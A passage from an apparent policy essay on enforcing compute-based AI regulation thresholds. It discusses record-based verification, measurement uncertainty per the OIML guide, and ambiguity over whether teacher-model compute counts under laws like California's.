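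The argument that an inexact conversion prevents enforcement is strong if the regulator has only the hours. It is much weaker if the regulator can demand the records behind the estimate, because the regulator then doesn't have to prove the total. The developer in this example must have misstated a specific figure that has a correct value, such as the number of tokens or the reading from its chips. Whether a developer processed 16 trillion tokens when it reported 8 trillion is an ordinary factual question. Forged logs would still be a problem, but they would be under an exact conversion too.

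Disputes over which operations count are more serious than either of these arguments implies. The OIML guide assumes that the measurer has already corrected for every significant known bias, and it applies only if the quantity is defined well enough to have "an essentially unique true value". Training compute often is not defined that well. In the example of a model near California's threshold, the developer knew exactly what its chips had done, but the total ranged from 9.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.31 × 10²⁶ operations because it was unclear which operations counted under the law. The gap can be far larger with a teacher model. In the earlier example of the distillation loophole, the total is either 2 × 10²⁵ or 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixteenfold difference that is much larger than ordinary errors in utilisation.

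Neither a guard band nor a better sensor can settle such a case, because the parties disagree about which quantity to measure. This is the easiest part of the problem for lawmakers to fix, since they can state in one sentence whether the teacher model's compute counts. Measuring utilisation, by comparison, takes equipment, access and trust.
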